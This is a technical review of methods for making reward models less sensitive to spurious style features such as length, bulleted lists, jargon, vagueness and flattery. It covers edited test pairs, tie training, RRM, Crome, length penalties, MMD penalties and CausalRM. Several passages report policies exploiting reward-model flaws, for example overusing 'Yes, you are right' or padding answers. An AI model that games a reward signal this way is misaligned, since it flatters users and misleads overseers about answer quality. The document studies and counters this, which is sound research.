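A model can exaggerate a preference only if the data contain one in the same direction, as they do here for structure and jargon. On structure, the models matched people. On jargon, they chose the edited response less often than expected from the training labels, while people rejected it four times out of five. The jargon result is better explained by the models applying a preference where people wouldn't. Technical terms in ordinary data often come with expertise, but the edits added them to answers that didn't need them.

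The models' preferences on length and vagueness are the opposite of those in the training labels. The formula for the style weight shows how this could happen with length. If longer responses in the data tend to be worse but lose less often than expected from their quality, a model can learn a positive weight on length even though longer responses lose slightly more than half the time. The models may also have kept preferences they had before training on these pairs.

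The 4.4% figure for vagueness needs particular caution. GPT-4o labeled which training responses were vague, and its instructions identified the chosen and rejected responses. This could have made it more likely to label the rejected response as vague.

It is also unclear how many of the winning responses in the sample people chose, although the paper describes them as human-chosen. According to *Skywork-Reward* (2024), which introduced the collection, its developers used scores from another reward model, ArmoRM, to help select 59,539 synthetic pairs. A preference for lists in these data could therefore come partly from a model.

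### Repairing the reward models with edited pairs

The same kind of edit can supply training data. The researchers took training pairs in which neither response had a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected response, and left the preference label unchanged. They made 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each feature, in some cases adding examples from Chatbot Arena, and trained the reward models further on this data.

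Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, stayed almost the same. The table breaks down the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals from the paper's ICLR 2026 conference version.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | Confidence interval for miscalibration |
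|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |

Miscalibration fell by an amount clearly distinguishable from zero only for jargon and vagueness. Skew fell for every feature, including structure and sycophancy, where the models hadn't exceeded the human rate before the added training. This is expected, because the response with the feature loses in every added pair. The method can correct a model that overvalues a feature, but it will overcorrect one that doesn't, so a developer should measure skew first and add pairs only for features where it exceeds the human rate.

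Training models on length, jargon and vagueness together reduced skew to 45.2% for length, just over 23% for jargon and 38.5% for vagueness, but lowered the RewardBench score by about 0.9%. The jargon figure is close to the human rate of 20.9%.

One reason for caution is that GPT-4o made the edits for both training and testing, using the same instructions. If it tends to use certain phrases when asked to add jargon, the reward models may have learned to penalise those phrases. Both responses in a test pair are rewrites, so a general penalty on rewritten text would cancel out, but a penalty on phrases that appear only in the jargon version wouldn't. Testing on edits from a different language model, or from people, would show whether the reward models penalise jargon in general or only GPT-4o's phrases.

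### Edits that change more than style

GPT-4o was instructed to make a response vaguer by touching on a wider range of aspects without much detail, and to reverse this by going into more depth on the most relevant aspect. The two versions therefore contain different information, so if the target is a useful answer, vagueness affects quality, not just style. A reward model that prefers the vague version still has a fault, but the test can't show which change caused the preference. In the paper's example, the base response is prose and the vague one is a bulleted list. Since the reward models chose structured responses 89.5% of the time, some of their apparent preference for vagueness may be a preference for lists.

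Other edits also changed content. The example for length takes a sentence about the benefits of exercise and adds a recommendation of at least 30 minutes a day and a mention of cortisol. The published instruction for removing structure is identical to the one for removing flattery. This is probably a copying error, because the reward models would be unlikely to have favoured the structured version so strongly if both versions had kept their lists. Even so, it prevents anyone from repeating that part of the study exactly.

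A developer can catch many of these faults by counting words, lists and other features before and after each edit, and by reading a sample. Reber and colleagues read edited text and found that some edits made no sense. For example, when GPT-4o had to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, it produced the phrase "annoyingly the same size". The researchers dropped data in which the feature was so poorly defined.

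*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) automates part of this checking. Its editor can mark an edit as infeasible, and a second language model judges each rewrite. Five automatic checks follow, one of which requires the rewrite to have between 0.75 and 1.30 times as many words as the original. The pipeline discards rewrites that fail. A developer who discards rewrites this way should also report how many failed, because the remaining responses may be those in which the feature was easiest to isolate.

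Even a careful edit changes some wording, and a model may react to the wording itself. Yang, Levy, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, changed the patient's gender in medical questions and found that 14.9% of a language model's answers changed. Rewording a question without changing its meaning also changes some answers, so they argue that this result doesn't show special sensitivity to gender. They recommend comparing the edit's effect with the effect of paraphrases that alter a similar amount of text. For a reward model, this means checking whether adding jargon moves the score more than a paraphrase of similar size does.

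Developers can also check whether a style effect is large enough to outweigh a mistake by comparing it with the effect of an error in the answer. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) started from 100 correct responses in each of four domains, including school mathematics and programming. One edit used a fixed rule, not a language model, to make the answer wrong, for example by changing a number or an operator. Another added a harmless prefix. In every domain, the error lowered the reward more than the prefix changed it.

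A style effect can also be measured by comparing an edited response with the rejected response from the same pair. *DynaCF* (2026) rewrites the preferred response in a training pair with neutral formatting and tone, leaves the rejected response unchanged, and records how much the score gap changes and whether the order reverses. If no valid edit exists for a pair, the method sets the pair's sensitivity to zero. That may be convenient in training, but in a diagnosis it would make the reward model look robust on pairs where the edit failed, so those pairs need to be counted separately.

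### Features nobody thought to edit

A reward model can pass every test on a list and still reward a spurious feature that the list leaves out. For example, none of the edits in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* would reveal a preference for invented citations. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) covers five features (length, paragraphs, overlap, exclamation marks and bold text) and acknowledges that it is unclear how well its method would work on others.

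This fault often appears only after optimisation, when the policy starts to overuse a feature that the developer never tested. To find candidates earlier, the developer can sample many responses to the same prompt and look for features that the highest-scoring ones share and the others lack. Any feature found this way is only correlated with high scores, so the developer then needs to test it with its own edit.

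*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) proposes using the reward model to guide the search for its own failures, on the grounds that each model misjudges different responses. This could find features that no person would have listed. But a high score for a strange response is a failure only if the response is bad. The reward model can't determine that, so the developer still needs people or an independent check to judge the responses the search finds.

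## Changing the data so that style stops predicting the label

The edited pairs in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* weakened even style preferences that hadn't been too strong, because the response with the added feature always lost. Other methods add pairs in which a style feature doesn't predict which response wins. Some of these methods work without a list of suspect features, some require the developer to name candidates such as length or emoji, and some require the developer to know what makes a response good.

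### Borrowing responses from other prompts

A developer who can't list the spurious features can still assume that many of them have nothing to do with the prompt. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) bases a method on this assumption. Its causal graph has two variables that can affect the label. The contextual signal depends on the prompt and both responses, and measures how much better one response meets the need in the prompt. The artefact depends only on the responses, and includes features such as length, bold text and stock phrases. The developer wants only the contextual signal to affect the label.

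Ordinary pairs can't reveal whether the unwanted arrow exists if the signal and the artefact always go together, so the method brings in responses from elsewhere. For each original pair, it picks two more pairs at random and borrows their four responses. Under the original prompt, the six responses form 15 pairs, which get their labels from three rules:

- The original pair keeps its label.
- In the eight pairs that match an original response with a borrowed one, the original response wins, even if annotators had rejected it.
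- The six pairs of borrowed responses count as ties.

For the oven question, "About 177 °C" would beat a bulleted answer about watering houseplants. The houseplant answer would tie with a plain answer about tax.

In the eight mixed pairs, half of the winners were originally chosen responses and half were originally rejected, and the same is true of the losers. Winners and losers in these pairs therefore have the same average length across the whole dataset, and the ties favour neither response. If a developer kept all 15 pairs, the winners' average length advantage would shrink to a fifteenth of its original size.

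Liu and colleagues scored a random half of the added pairs with an ordinary reward model and kept only those on which its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. This expanded the collection from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million. The preferred response was longer than the rejected one in about 60% of the original pairs, and the lengths were much closer to balanced in the enlarged collection.

The table gives accuracy on RewardBench for reward models built from the same 9-billion-parameter language model.

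| Training data | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 97.8% | 51.5% | 78.5% | 94.6% | 80.6% |
| Original and added pairs | 96.5% | 65.6% | 83.9% | 90.6% | 84.2% |

The policies improved more. The researchers used each reward model to choose training pairs for DPO, then tested the resulting policies on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic comparison with GPT-4's answers. The length-adjusted win rate was 33.5% with the ordinary reward model and 52.5% with the new one, and the average answer length fell from 2,416 to 1,723 characters. Leaving out the ties lowered the win rate only to 51.7%, so the mixed pairs accounted for nearly all of the gain. Some of the gain may come from training on more than three times as many pairs.

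The paper claims that this training removes the causal arrow from the artefact to the label. That is true of the added pairs, but the original pairs stay in the training set with their original labels. A flexible model could therefore learn to reward length only when both responses address the prompt.

The method also can't balance a feature that depends on the prompt, such as agreement with the user. A borrowed response doesn't address this user's opinion, so a flattering original response is always preferred over it, and the added pairs never penalize flattery.

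The fall in reasoning accuracy may be another side effect. Two borrowed solutions tie even if only one contains an arithmetic error, since both are useless for the new prompt. If the model learns from such ties to pay less attention to arithmetic errors, it will judge mathematics less well. Liu and colleagues suggest that these artefacts affect mathematics and code less, which would explain why accuracy did not improve but not why it fell.

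### Ties with random labels

The two oven answers are a tie, but the annotator had to pick one. Moya and colleagues propose tie training, in which the developer labels such pairs at random without changing the training loss. Including each pair twice, with opposite labels, has the same effect on average.

Random labels shrink the score gap between tied responses. Suppose the reward model scores the bulleted answer 0.8 higher than the plain one. As in the earlier example, a label for the bulleted answer pushes the gap wider by 0.31, and a label for the plain answer pushes it narrower by 0.69. The two labels are equally likely, so the average push is 0.19 towards zero. Labels that contradict the model's current ranking push harder than labels that confirm it because the loss is convex, which means that its slope gets steeper as a prediction gets worse.

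For a gap of $m$, the average loss over the two labels and its slope are

$$\ell(m) = -\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big], \qquad \ell'(m) = \tfrac12\tanh(m/2).$$

The slope is zero only when $m = 0$, so the pair stops changing the model once the model scores the two responses equally. If the plain answer always wins, the slope never reaches zero. Its size is still 0.5 when $m = 0$, and enough such pairs would make the model penalise bullets.

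The tied responses have the same quality, so training can close the gap only by changing the weights on other features. The formula for the style weight shows the effect on a whole dataset. Ties add nothing to the winners' average lead $\mu$, because each response wins half the time. They add nothing to $\Sigma_{cc}$ or $\Sigma_{cs}$ either, because the difference in quality is zero. If ties make up a share $\tau$ of the training pairs and their mean squared difference in style is $T$, the only change to the formula is that

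$$\Sigma_{ss} \quad\text{becomes}\quad \Sigma_{ss} + \frac{\tau}{1-\tau}\,T.$$

This term appears in the denominator of the style weight but not in the numerator, so adding ties always brings the weight closer to zero. In the earlier example, where winners led by 0.2 on quality and 0.15 on length, training gave quality a weight of 0.34 and length 0.09. If 30% of the pairs are ties with typical differences in length, the weights become 0.37 and 0.06. If the mean squared length difference in the ties is five times as large, they become 0.39 and 0.02. Ties therefore help most when their responses differ greatly in style.

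Adding ties lowers accuracy on similar data when the model measures quality imperfectly, because length then helps it guess which response is better. In the earlier case, with a correlation of 0.6 between length and quality and a noise variance of 1, adding the same 30% of strongly contrasting ties would raise accuracy on reversed data from 60.7% to 71.3%. It would also lower accuracy on similar data from 78.5% to 77.2%, so a developer who judged the method only by held-out accuracy would reject it.

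### The hotel experiment

Moya and colleagues tested tie training on the hotel choices described earlier. They trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on 5,000 ordinary pairs, and other copies of it on the same pairs plus enough ties to make up 30% of the total. Each tie paired two hotels of nearly equal quality.

In an informative tie, one hotel, chosen at random, had the best value of every irrelevant detail and the other had the worst. In a non-informative tie, the details correlated with quality as they did in the ordinary pairs, so two hotels of nearly equal quality also had similar details. Some training sets included both kinds of tie. The table shows how often each model picked the better hotel when the correlation between details and quality stayed the same, disappeared or reversed.

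| Training data | Same | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.25% | 74.00% | 64.20% |
| With informative ties | 92.40% | 82.85% | 86.70% |
| With ties, 25% of them informative | 89.40% | 83.40% | 83.20% |
| With ties, 10% of them informative | 90.75% | 84.10% | 81.70% |
| With non-informative ties | 91.20% | 81.85% | 76.90% |

The models trained with ties had more training data than the first model, but this doesn't explain the whole improvement. Adding informative ties raised accuracy on reversed data by 22 percentage points, while adding the same number of non-informative ties raised it by 13.

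Even with informative ties, the model probably still gave the details some weight. A model that ignored them would be about equally accurate in all three tests, but this one fell from 92% to 83% when the correlation disappeared. Its higher score on reversed data is consistent with this. In that test, the details almost always point in the opposite direction from quality, so a small weight on them brings two hotels' scores closer together without changing their order. When the details are random, the same weight can put the worse of two similar hotels ahead.

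Even a modest number of ties had a large effect. In a separate series of runs, accuracy on reversed data rose from 64.1% without ties to 75.5% when ties made up 10% of the data, and to 86.4% when they made up half. The researchers could build these ties because they had defined the hotels' true quality themselves. They describe tests on natural preference data as an important next step.

### Finding ties and choosing among them

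Moya and colleagues suggest three ways to make ties, depending on what the developer knows. If the developer knows the spurious feature, they can edit it directly. If they only suspect certain features, such as verbosity and formatting, they can rewrite a response to vary several of them while preserving its content. If they have no candidate features, they can pair responses from other prompts, as in *RRM*. A varied set of ties can also reduce the weight on a feature that nobody has named, as long as some of the tied responses differ in it.

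Many developers discard pairs that could serve as ties. The HelpSteer3-Preference team excluded pairs whose average preference rounded to zero, and many pairs with similar quality scores had been removed from the collection that Liu and colleagues used. These pairs need checking, because an average of zero can also mean that half of the annotators strongly preferred each response. If annotators were forced to choose between tied responses, the developer should replace their choices with random labels, because those choices may reflect the preference that the ties are supposed to remove.

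With a large pool and a limited training budget, some ties are worth more than others. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, first train a model on ordinary pairs and then measure the score gap it gives to each tie. A tie with no gap teaches the model nothing. If style differences in the pool follow a normal distribution with the same pattern of correlations as the ordinary pairs, the expected benefit of a tie with gap $m$ is proportional to

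$$m\tanh(m/2).$$

A tie with a score gap of 2 should reduce reliance on style about 12 times as much as one with a gap of 0.5. The simplest rule is to keep the ties with the largest gaps, whichever response scores higher.

The researchers compared this rule with random selection on two tasks. One was a new version of the hotel task, and the other used pairs of safe and unsafe responses, with emoji added so that the number of emoji predicted which response was safe. The table shows accuracy after the correlation reversed, with 500 ties in the training data.

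| Task | Random ties | Ties with the largest gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emoji | 59.3% | 68.4% |

On hotels, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones, and on emoji, 500 selected ties did. The advantage of selection shrinks as the budget approaches the size of the pool, because both rules then keep nearly the same ties.

They also tried a more computationally intensive rule that estimates how each tie would change the model's reliance on style, accounting for how the other weights would adjust. In a linear model, these estimates had the right sign for 99.8% of ties and correctly identified some that made the reliance worse. In the language models, this rule performed about as well as the simple one on hotels and worse on emoji.

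The simple rule could fail on natural data, where some pairs labelled as ties differ in quality. A large gap may then reflect a real difference that the annotators missed. Selecting the largest gaps would pick those mislabelled pairs first, and giving them random labels would train the model to ignore the difference. The experiments avoided most of this risk by changing only irrelevant details or emoji, so a developer who uses the rule on natural pairs should review the selected ties by hand.

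### When nobody can see the true quality

The main objection to tie training is that someone has to judge the two responses equal. If annotators can't tell that a confident answer is wrong, they will call it a tie with a hesitant answer that is right. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that exact equality is hard to verify because developers have to estimate quality from noisy feedback or imperfect reward models.

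A short calculation shows what biased ties would teach. Suppose the judge values an extra unit of length as much as $b$ units of quality. When this judge declares a tie, the longer response is really worse, and the differences satisfy $D_c = -b\,D_s$. With weights $\theta_c$ on quality and $\theta_s$ on length, the model's score gap for the pair is

$$\theta_c D_c + \theta_s D_s = (\theta_s - b\,\theta_c)\,D_s.$$

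Random labels push this gap to zero, which happens when $\theta_s = b\,\theta_c$. The model then trades length against quality at the same rate as the judge. Training on ties therefore removes the weight on length only if the judge is unbiased, and otherwise pulls that weight towards the judge's own bias.

Ties still protect the model, but only as far as the best available judgement allows. Suppose hurried annotators have a $b$ of 0.3, and a panel with sources and plenty of time has a $b$ of 0.1. Training on the annotators' labels gives a ratio of 0.3, and adding the panel's ties moves it towards 0.1. The panel has to judge only the ties, perhaps a few hundred pairs, while the annotators label tens of thousands.

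This answer is convincing if careful judgement is less biased than the original labels. If the same confident tone misleads the panel as much as it misled the original annotators, the panel's ties won't help, and if it misleads the panel more, they will do harm. Tie training is therefore best suited to correlations that come from how responses were sampled, or to mistakes that more time and knowledge can fix. When no available judge can check a claim, the developer needs another way to find out whether it is true.

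### Rewriting responses at a different length

If length is the only feature a developer suspects, they can change it directly. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) argue in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* that methods such as *RRM* don't intervene on length itself and so can't fully separate it from content. They rewrite responses in two ways. One changes the length but keeps the meaning, for example by adding or cutting filler. The other keeps roughly the same length but changes the content, for example by removing a detail or substituting a false one.

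The researchers use the first kind to test each training pair. Suppose a reward model scores a 300-word response A higher than a 100-word response B. The method shortens A to about 100 words without changing its meaning. If the reward model now scores B higher, the preference has flipped. The researchers repeat this with several rewrites of each response, and attribute the original preference to length if more than half of the comparisons flip.

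For these pairs, Kim and colleagues add a training example in which B beats the shortened A. They also add examples in which A beats a degraded version of itself of the same length, so that the model still has to use content. A classifier checks whether each rewrite preserved the meaning. They report that the resulting reward models had less length bias and that the policies gave more concise answers.

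The method assumes that, once two responses have the same length, the reward model's preference between them reflects their content. This assumption fails if the model scores content inaccurately. Annotators may have chosen response A because it was correct, while the reward model scored it highly only because it was long. Shortening A would then flip the model's preference, and the new training example would train it to prefer a wrong answer to a correct one. A developer can limit these errors by having a person check a sample of the flipped pairs before training on them.

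### Starting from what makes an answer good

It may be easier to say what makes an answer good than to list everything that doesn't. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, propose a method called Crome that has a language model identify the causal drivers:

1. The language model reads a question with its two answers and names the attributes that determine quality, such as factual accuracy or relevance.
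2. It rewrites an answer to strengthen or weaken one of these attributes. A strengthened answer beats the original, and the original beats a weakened one.
3. The method places pairs of answers, including the rewritten ones, under an unrelated question and labels them as ties.
4. An ordinary reward model scores the new pairs, and the developer keeps those on which it is wrong or uncertain.

The ties are necessary because strengthening an attribute usually changes the style too. A clearer answer may also be longer, so a model trained only on the rewrites could learn to reward length again. When the same two answers are paired with an unrelated question and labeled a tie, their difference in length no longer predicts a winner.

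The researchers trained reward models on UltraFeedback and compared Crome with ordinary training and with *RRM*. The table gives each method's RewardBench accuracy for one 9-billion-parameter model that compares two responses directly.

| Method | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% | 81.2% |
| RRM | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% | 82.5% |
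| Crome | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% | 87.8% |

Crome had the highest average in all six combinations of base model and reward-model type. Its gains over *RRM* were mostly in safety and reasoning. On hard chat comparisons, Crome did worse than *RRM* in three of the six combinations.

Srivastava and colleagues also used reWordBench, which alters inputs in ways that shouldn't affect the ranking, such as paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text. Crome was more accurate than *RRM* on 21 of 23 alterations. But Crome's accuracy still fell 19.8% from its RewardBench score, compared with 21.5% for *RRM*. Most of Crome's lead on altered inputs therefore comes from its higher accuracy on the original inputs, and only a small part from being less sensitive to the alterations.

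Every version trained with ties did better than one trained on the causal rewrites alone. Ties made by placing the answers under an unrelated question gave the best results on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best ties came from rewriting the losing answer to match the winner's content while keeping its own style. These rewrites are imperfect because changing the content often changes the style, and vice versa. The researchers prefer unrelated questions because they require no rewriting.

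The paper's theoretical guarantee has a similar problem. It assumes that changing a causal attribute doesn't change any spurious one, but in the paper's own example, changing a response's clarity can also change its length.

Crome also depends on the language model that writes the rubric. If that model lists thoroughness as a mark of quality for every question, it will produce longer answers and label them as winners, which replaces the annotators' stylistic bias with the model's. When the researchers used a weaker open model instead of Gemini 2.0 Flash, average RewardBench accuracy was 85.2%, still above *RRM*'s 82.5%. So the method doesn't need the strongest available model, but two models can share the same stylistic bias. A developer can guard against this bias by comparing the rubric's attributes with the target they wrote down before examining the data, and by measuring whether the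 strengthened answers are longer.

### Collecting balanced data from the start

A developer who is still collecting data can prevent some correlations. Annotator confounding is the easiest to prevent, because the developer can assign prompts to annotators at random instead of having them judge answers to their own prompts. In the earlier example, researchers and casual users would then both judge answers to the researchers' technical questions, and the developer could measure how each group responds to a longer answer.

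Full randomisation may be impractical because casual users can't check, for example, an answer about protein folding. Partial randomisation still helps. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's reward models did better on mismatched pairs when the training data included a few such pairs than when it included none.

Random assignment doesn't separate length from quality within the responses. For that, the developer has to vary both deliberately. For each prompt, a writer or a language model can produce four responses:

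| | Concise | Padded |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct and concise | Correct and padded |
| Wrong | Wrong and concise | Wrong and padded |

These four responses form six pairs. Two pairs differ only in correctness and two only in length. In the remaining two, the correct response is longer in one and shorter in the other, so length and correctness are uncorrelated across the six. When the correlation is zero, the earlier formula gives length no weight even if the model's measure of quality is very noisy, provided that annotators judge quality alone. If the correlation were 0.9, a regression would also need about five times as many pairs to estimate the weight on length with the same precision.

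If annotators reward length, balanced data will reproduce that bias, but the developer can see it. Pairs that differ only in length are ties if the target is a correct and useful answer. If annotators choose the padded response in 60% of these pairs, the developer has measured their bias directly and can replace those labels with random ones for training. Responses written to order may not resemble what a policy produces, so a developer can use them for part of a dataset and collect the rest from real model outputs.

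When features still occur together in the data, recording the annotator's reason for each label can help. In the PRISM pair about the president of South Africa, the first training step gave equal credit to correctness and length. An annotator who adds "it names the current president" identifies correctness as the reason for the choice.

*ReCouPLe* (2026), a method for learning rewards from preferences between robot behaviours, trains on the reasons annotators give for their choices. It turns each reason into a direction in the model's internal representation, and trains the score to depend on the part of the behaviour's representation that lies along that direction. For chatbot data, a simpler option is to have annotators choose from a short list of reasons, and to check whether they often choose "more detailed" when the extra words add nothing.

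This works only if the annotators' reasons are true, and Wu's experiment suggests that annotators will think of some reasons only after choosing. Developers can test a reason by editing the response. If an annotator says that a citation decided the choice, removing the citation should change which response other annotators choose from the same pair.

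## Changing the objective or the model's representation

A developer can also leave the pairs and labels unchanged and instead change the loss or restrict which parts of the model's internal representation can affect the score. The preference loss doesn't distinguish useful features from spurious ones, so these methods need that information from elsewhere. Some use a measured feature such as length, and others use a record of who judged each pair or an assumption about how the data arose.

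### Early remedies for length

Yang and colleagues mention two remedies from 2024 that target length alone. One, by Park and colleagues, adds a length term to DPO. In its simplest form, the training objective subtracts a charge of $\alpha$ per word from the reward. Solving for the reward as before gives the loss for one pair:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + \alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\right)$$

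Here $|y|$ is the number of words. In a log-linear policy that has length as a feature, the new term leaves the best-fitting log odds unchanged, so the length weight falls by exactly $\alpha/\beta$ to offset it. If ordinary DPO would give length a weight of 0.3 in log odds, $\alpha = 0.3$ cancels that weight and $\alpha = 0.5$ turns it into a penalty of 0.2.

The correction works the same way whether the weight on length came from biased annotators or from the sample of responses. But when choosing $\alpha$, the developer can't tell from the labels how much of the length effect is spurious. The penalty per word is also the same for a recipe as for a one-line fact.

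The other remedy, ODIN, trains a reward model with one output head to capture length and another to capture content quality, then uses only the quality head for reinforcement learning. This avoids having to choose a per-word penalty, but if better answers in the data tend to be longer, discarding the length head can also remove some of the reward for their quality. The next section covers evidence of this harm. Both remedies address only length, not other style features, and neither uses information about annotators, so they can't correct annotator confounding.

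### Matching scores across levels of a feature

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang and colleagues propose a penalty that works for any feature a developer can measure. They aim for counterfactual invariance, which means that a response's score stays the same when only that feature changes. Checking this directly requires two versions of each response, which they consider hard to produce, so they instead require the score to be statistically independent of the feature in the existing data. For length, this means that short and long responses must have the same distribution of scores.

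To enforce this, they sort responses into bins by length and penalise differences between the bins. They measure the differences by maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. For two distributions of scores, $P$ and $Q$, it is

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \sup_{f \in \mathcal F}\big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim P}[f(a)] - \mathbb{E}_{b\sim Q}[f(b)]\big)^2.$$

In words, the measure searches a class of smooth functions $\mathcal F$ for the one whose average differs most between the two groups, and squares that difference. If the only function allowed were the score itself, the result would be the squared difference between the average scores. A richer class also detects differences in spread and shape. The full training loss is

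$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big] + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \mathrm{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'}),$$

where $P_m$ is the distribution of scores in bin $m$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty causes problems when longer responses really are better. Suppose a dataset has 100 short and 100 long responses, and a perfect reward model gives 1 to every good response and 0 to every bad one.

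| | Good | Bad | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short responses | 30 | 70 | 0.3 |
| Long responses | 70 | 30 | 0.7 |

The averages differ by 0.4, so the penalty is positive even though the model makes no mistakes. If the model still gives 100 high scores, matching the groups means giving 50 to each. The penalty then removes information about quality from the scores, because at least 20 bad short responses score 1 and at least 20 good long responses score 0.

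Independence isn't always necessary for counterfactual invariance, although Wang and colleagues call it a necessary condition. In the example, a perfect model still gives a bad response 0 after padding, so it is invariant to padding, yet its scores aren't independent of length in the data. Independence is necessary only if nothing else links length with quality. The penalty therefore suits annotator bias in a dataset where short and long responses are equally good. If half of each group were good and biased labels had trained the model to add 0.2 to the score of every long response, the penalty would push it to drop the 0.2 and wouldn't affect a perfect model.

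A second version of the method applies the penalty separately to chosen and rejected responses. Suppose each pair in the example contains one good and one bad response, and annotators always choose the good one. Every chosen response should score 1 and every rejected response 0, whatever its length, so a perfect model incurs no penalty. This conditional version can therefore handle a correlation that comes from sampling when the labels are correct, at least when quality is this simple. It does less well when annotators are biased. If they sometimes choose a bad response because it is long, the long chosen responses are worse on average than the short ones, and equalising the two groups' scores unfairly favours long responses.

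### What the penalty achieved

Wang and colleagues' test with the phrase "Yes, you are right" fits this analysis, since the correlation came from sampling and the labels were sound. After reinforcement learning, they sampled 50 responses to each test prompt and measured the share of prompts for which all 50 contained the phrase. The share was 92.7% with an ordinary reward model, 62.6% with the unconditional penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one. The measure is strict, so a policy that used the phrase in 49 of 50 responses to every prompt would score 0%.

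In another test, the researchers filtered reviews so that every positive one mentioned a particular concept, such as the acting in a film, and then measured how far mentioning the concept shifted the model's predictions towards positive or negative. Averaged over three concepts in film reviews, the size of this shift fell from 18.2 with ordinary training to 11.7 with the unconditional penalty and 6.2 with the conditional one. But accuracy on reviews that mentioned the concept rose from 73.9% to 88.0% with the unconditional penalty and fell to 57.6% with the conditional one. The smallest shift isn't clearly the best result, because a model that is barely better than guessing will show little bias of any kind. On restaurant reviews that mentioned the concept, accuracy was above 97% with either penalty.

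For length, the researchers report that policies trained with either version beat the starting model more often than policies trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty did. They also found that a larger $\lambda$ moved shorter responses up the ranking. This confirms that $\lambda$ affects how the model treats length, but it doesn't show which value is right.

Neither version uses any information about annotators, so they can't correct annotator confounding.

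### Splitting the representation

The MMD penalty needs a named feature. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning*, Yang and colleagues propose CausalRM, which doesn't. It divides a language model's representation of the prompt and response, $h$, into two parts. The causal part, $z^c$, is a list of 128 numbers, and the non-causal part, $z^{nc}$, is a list of 512. Training combines several components:

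1. A reward head computes the score from $z^c$ alone and learns from the usual preference loss.
2. An adversarial head learns to predict the preferred response from $z^{nc}$. The network that produces $z^{nc}$ receives the reversed gradient, so it learns to make that prediction fail.
3. A decoder reconstructs $h$ from the two parts together, which discourages the model from throwing information away.
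4. Two Kullback–Leibler penalties, $K_c$ and $K_{nc}$, limit how much information each part can carry.

The part of the model that splits the representation therefore minimises

$$\ell_{\mathrm{pref}} + \lambda_1 K_c + \lambda_2 K_{nc} + \lambda_3\, \ell_{\mathrm{rec}} - \lambda_4\, \ell_{\mathrm{adv}}.$$

The method is meant to store length and flattery in $z^{nc}$, where the reward head can't use them, but the adversarial term pushes out any feature that predicts the label. If longer responses win more often, the adversarial head can use length to predict the label, so training removes length from $z^{nc}$. Reconstructing $h$ still requires length, which then has to be stored in $z^c$. The limit on $z^c$ doesn't specifically exclude spurious features either, because training under that limit tends to keep whatever most reduces the preference loss.

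Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's adversarial model avoided this problem because its adversary predicted the annotator's aim, which the developer had recorded. CausalRM's adversary has only the preference labels, so CausalRM cannot detect annotator confounding. If annotators reward length, CausalRM has no basis for treating length as non-causal.

### CausalRM's results

Yang and colleagues nevertheless report consistent improvements. They trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on pairs of correct and incorrect mathematics solutions and, for dialogue, on HH-RLHF. The table compares CausalRM with an ordinary reward model and with InfoRM, which compresses the representation but doesn't split it. The first six rows give accuracy on preference pairs. For the rows with a planted phrase, the researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected responses in training,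 and to 30% of both in the test. The last two rows give the share of problems that the final policy solved.

| Test | Ordinary | InfoRM | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, same source | 67.9% | 66.1% | 70.1% |
| Mathematics, other sources | 83.0% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Dialogue, same source | 70.6% | 70.8% | 72.3% |
| Dialogue, other sources | 59.7% | 59.8% | 62.3% |
| Dialogue with planted phrase, same source | 59.2% | 66.8% | 70.6% |
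| Dialogue with planted phrase, other sources | 53.9% | 57.3% | 61.2% |
| Policy's answers, same source | 67.8% | 48.0% | 74.0% |
| Policy's answers, other sources | 83.1% | 49.9% | 89.6% |

The policy trained with InfoRM did badly mainly because it stopped putting its final answer in the required box, so the scoring program couldn't read it. The best alternative to CausalRM, GoalRM, produced policies that solved 72.5% and 88.5% of the problems, which was 1.5 and 1.1 percentage points below CausalRM's results.

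The planted phrase gives the clearest evidence about spurious features. CausalRM's accuracy on the same-source test was only 1.7 percentage points lower than when it was trained on unaltered data, while the ordinary model's was 11.4 points lower. This is surprising, since the phrase predicted the label well and nothing in the objective marked it as spurious. Ablations removing one component at a time suggest that the adversarial head was not the main reason for the smaller drop. Without it, accuracy was 67.3%, still 8.1 points above the ordinary model. Without the two limits on information, accuracy fell to 46.0%, which is worse than guessing. The limits matter, but it isn't clear why they would suppress this phrase, so they may not suppress other spurious features.

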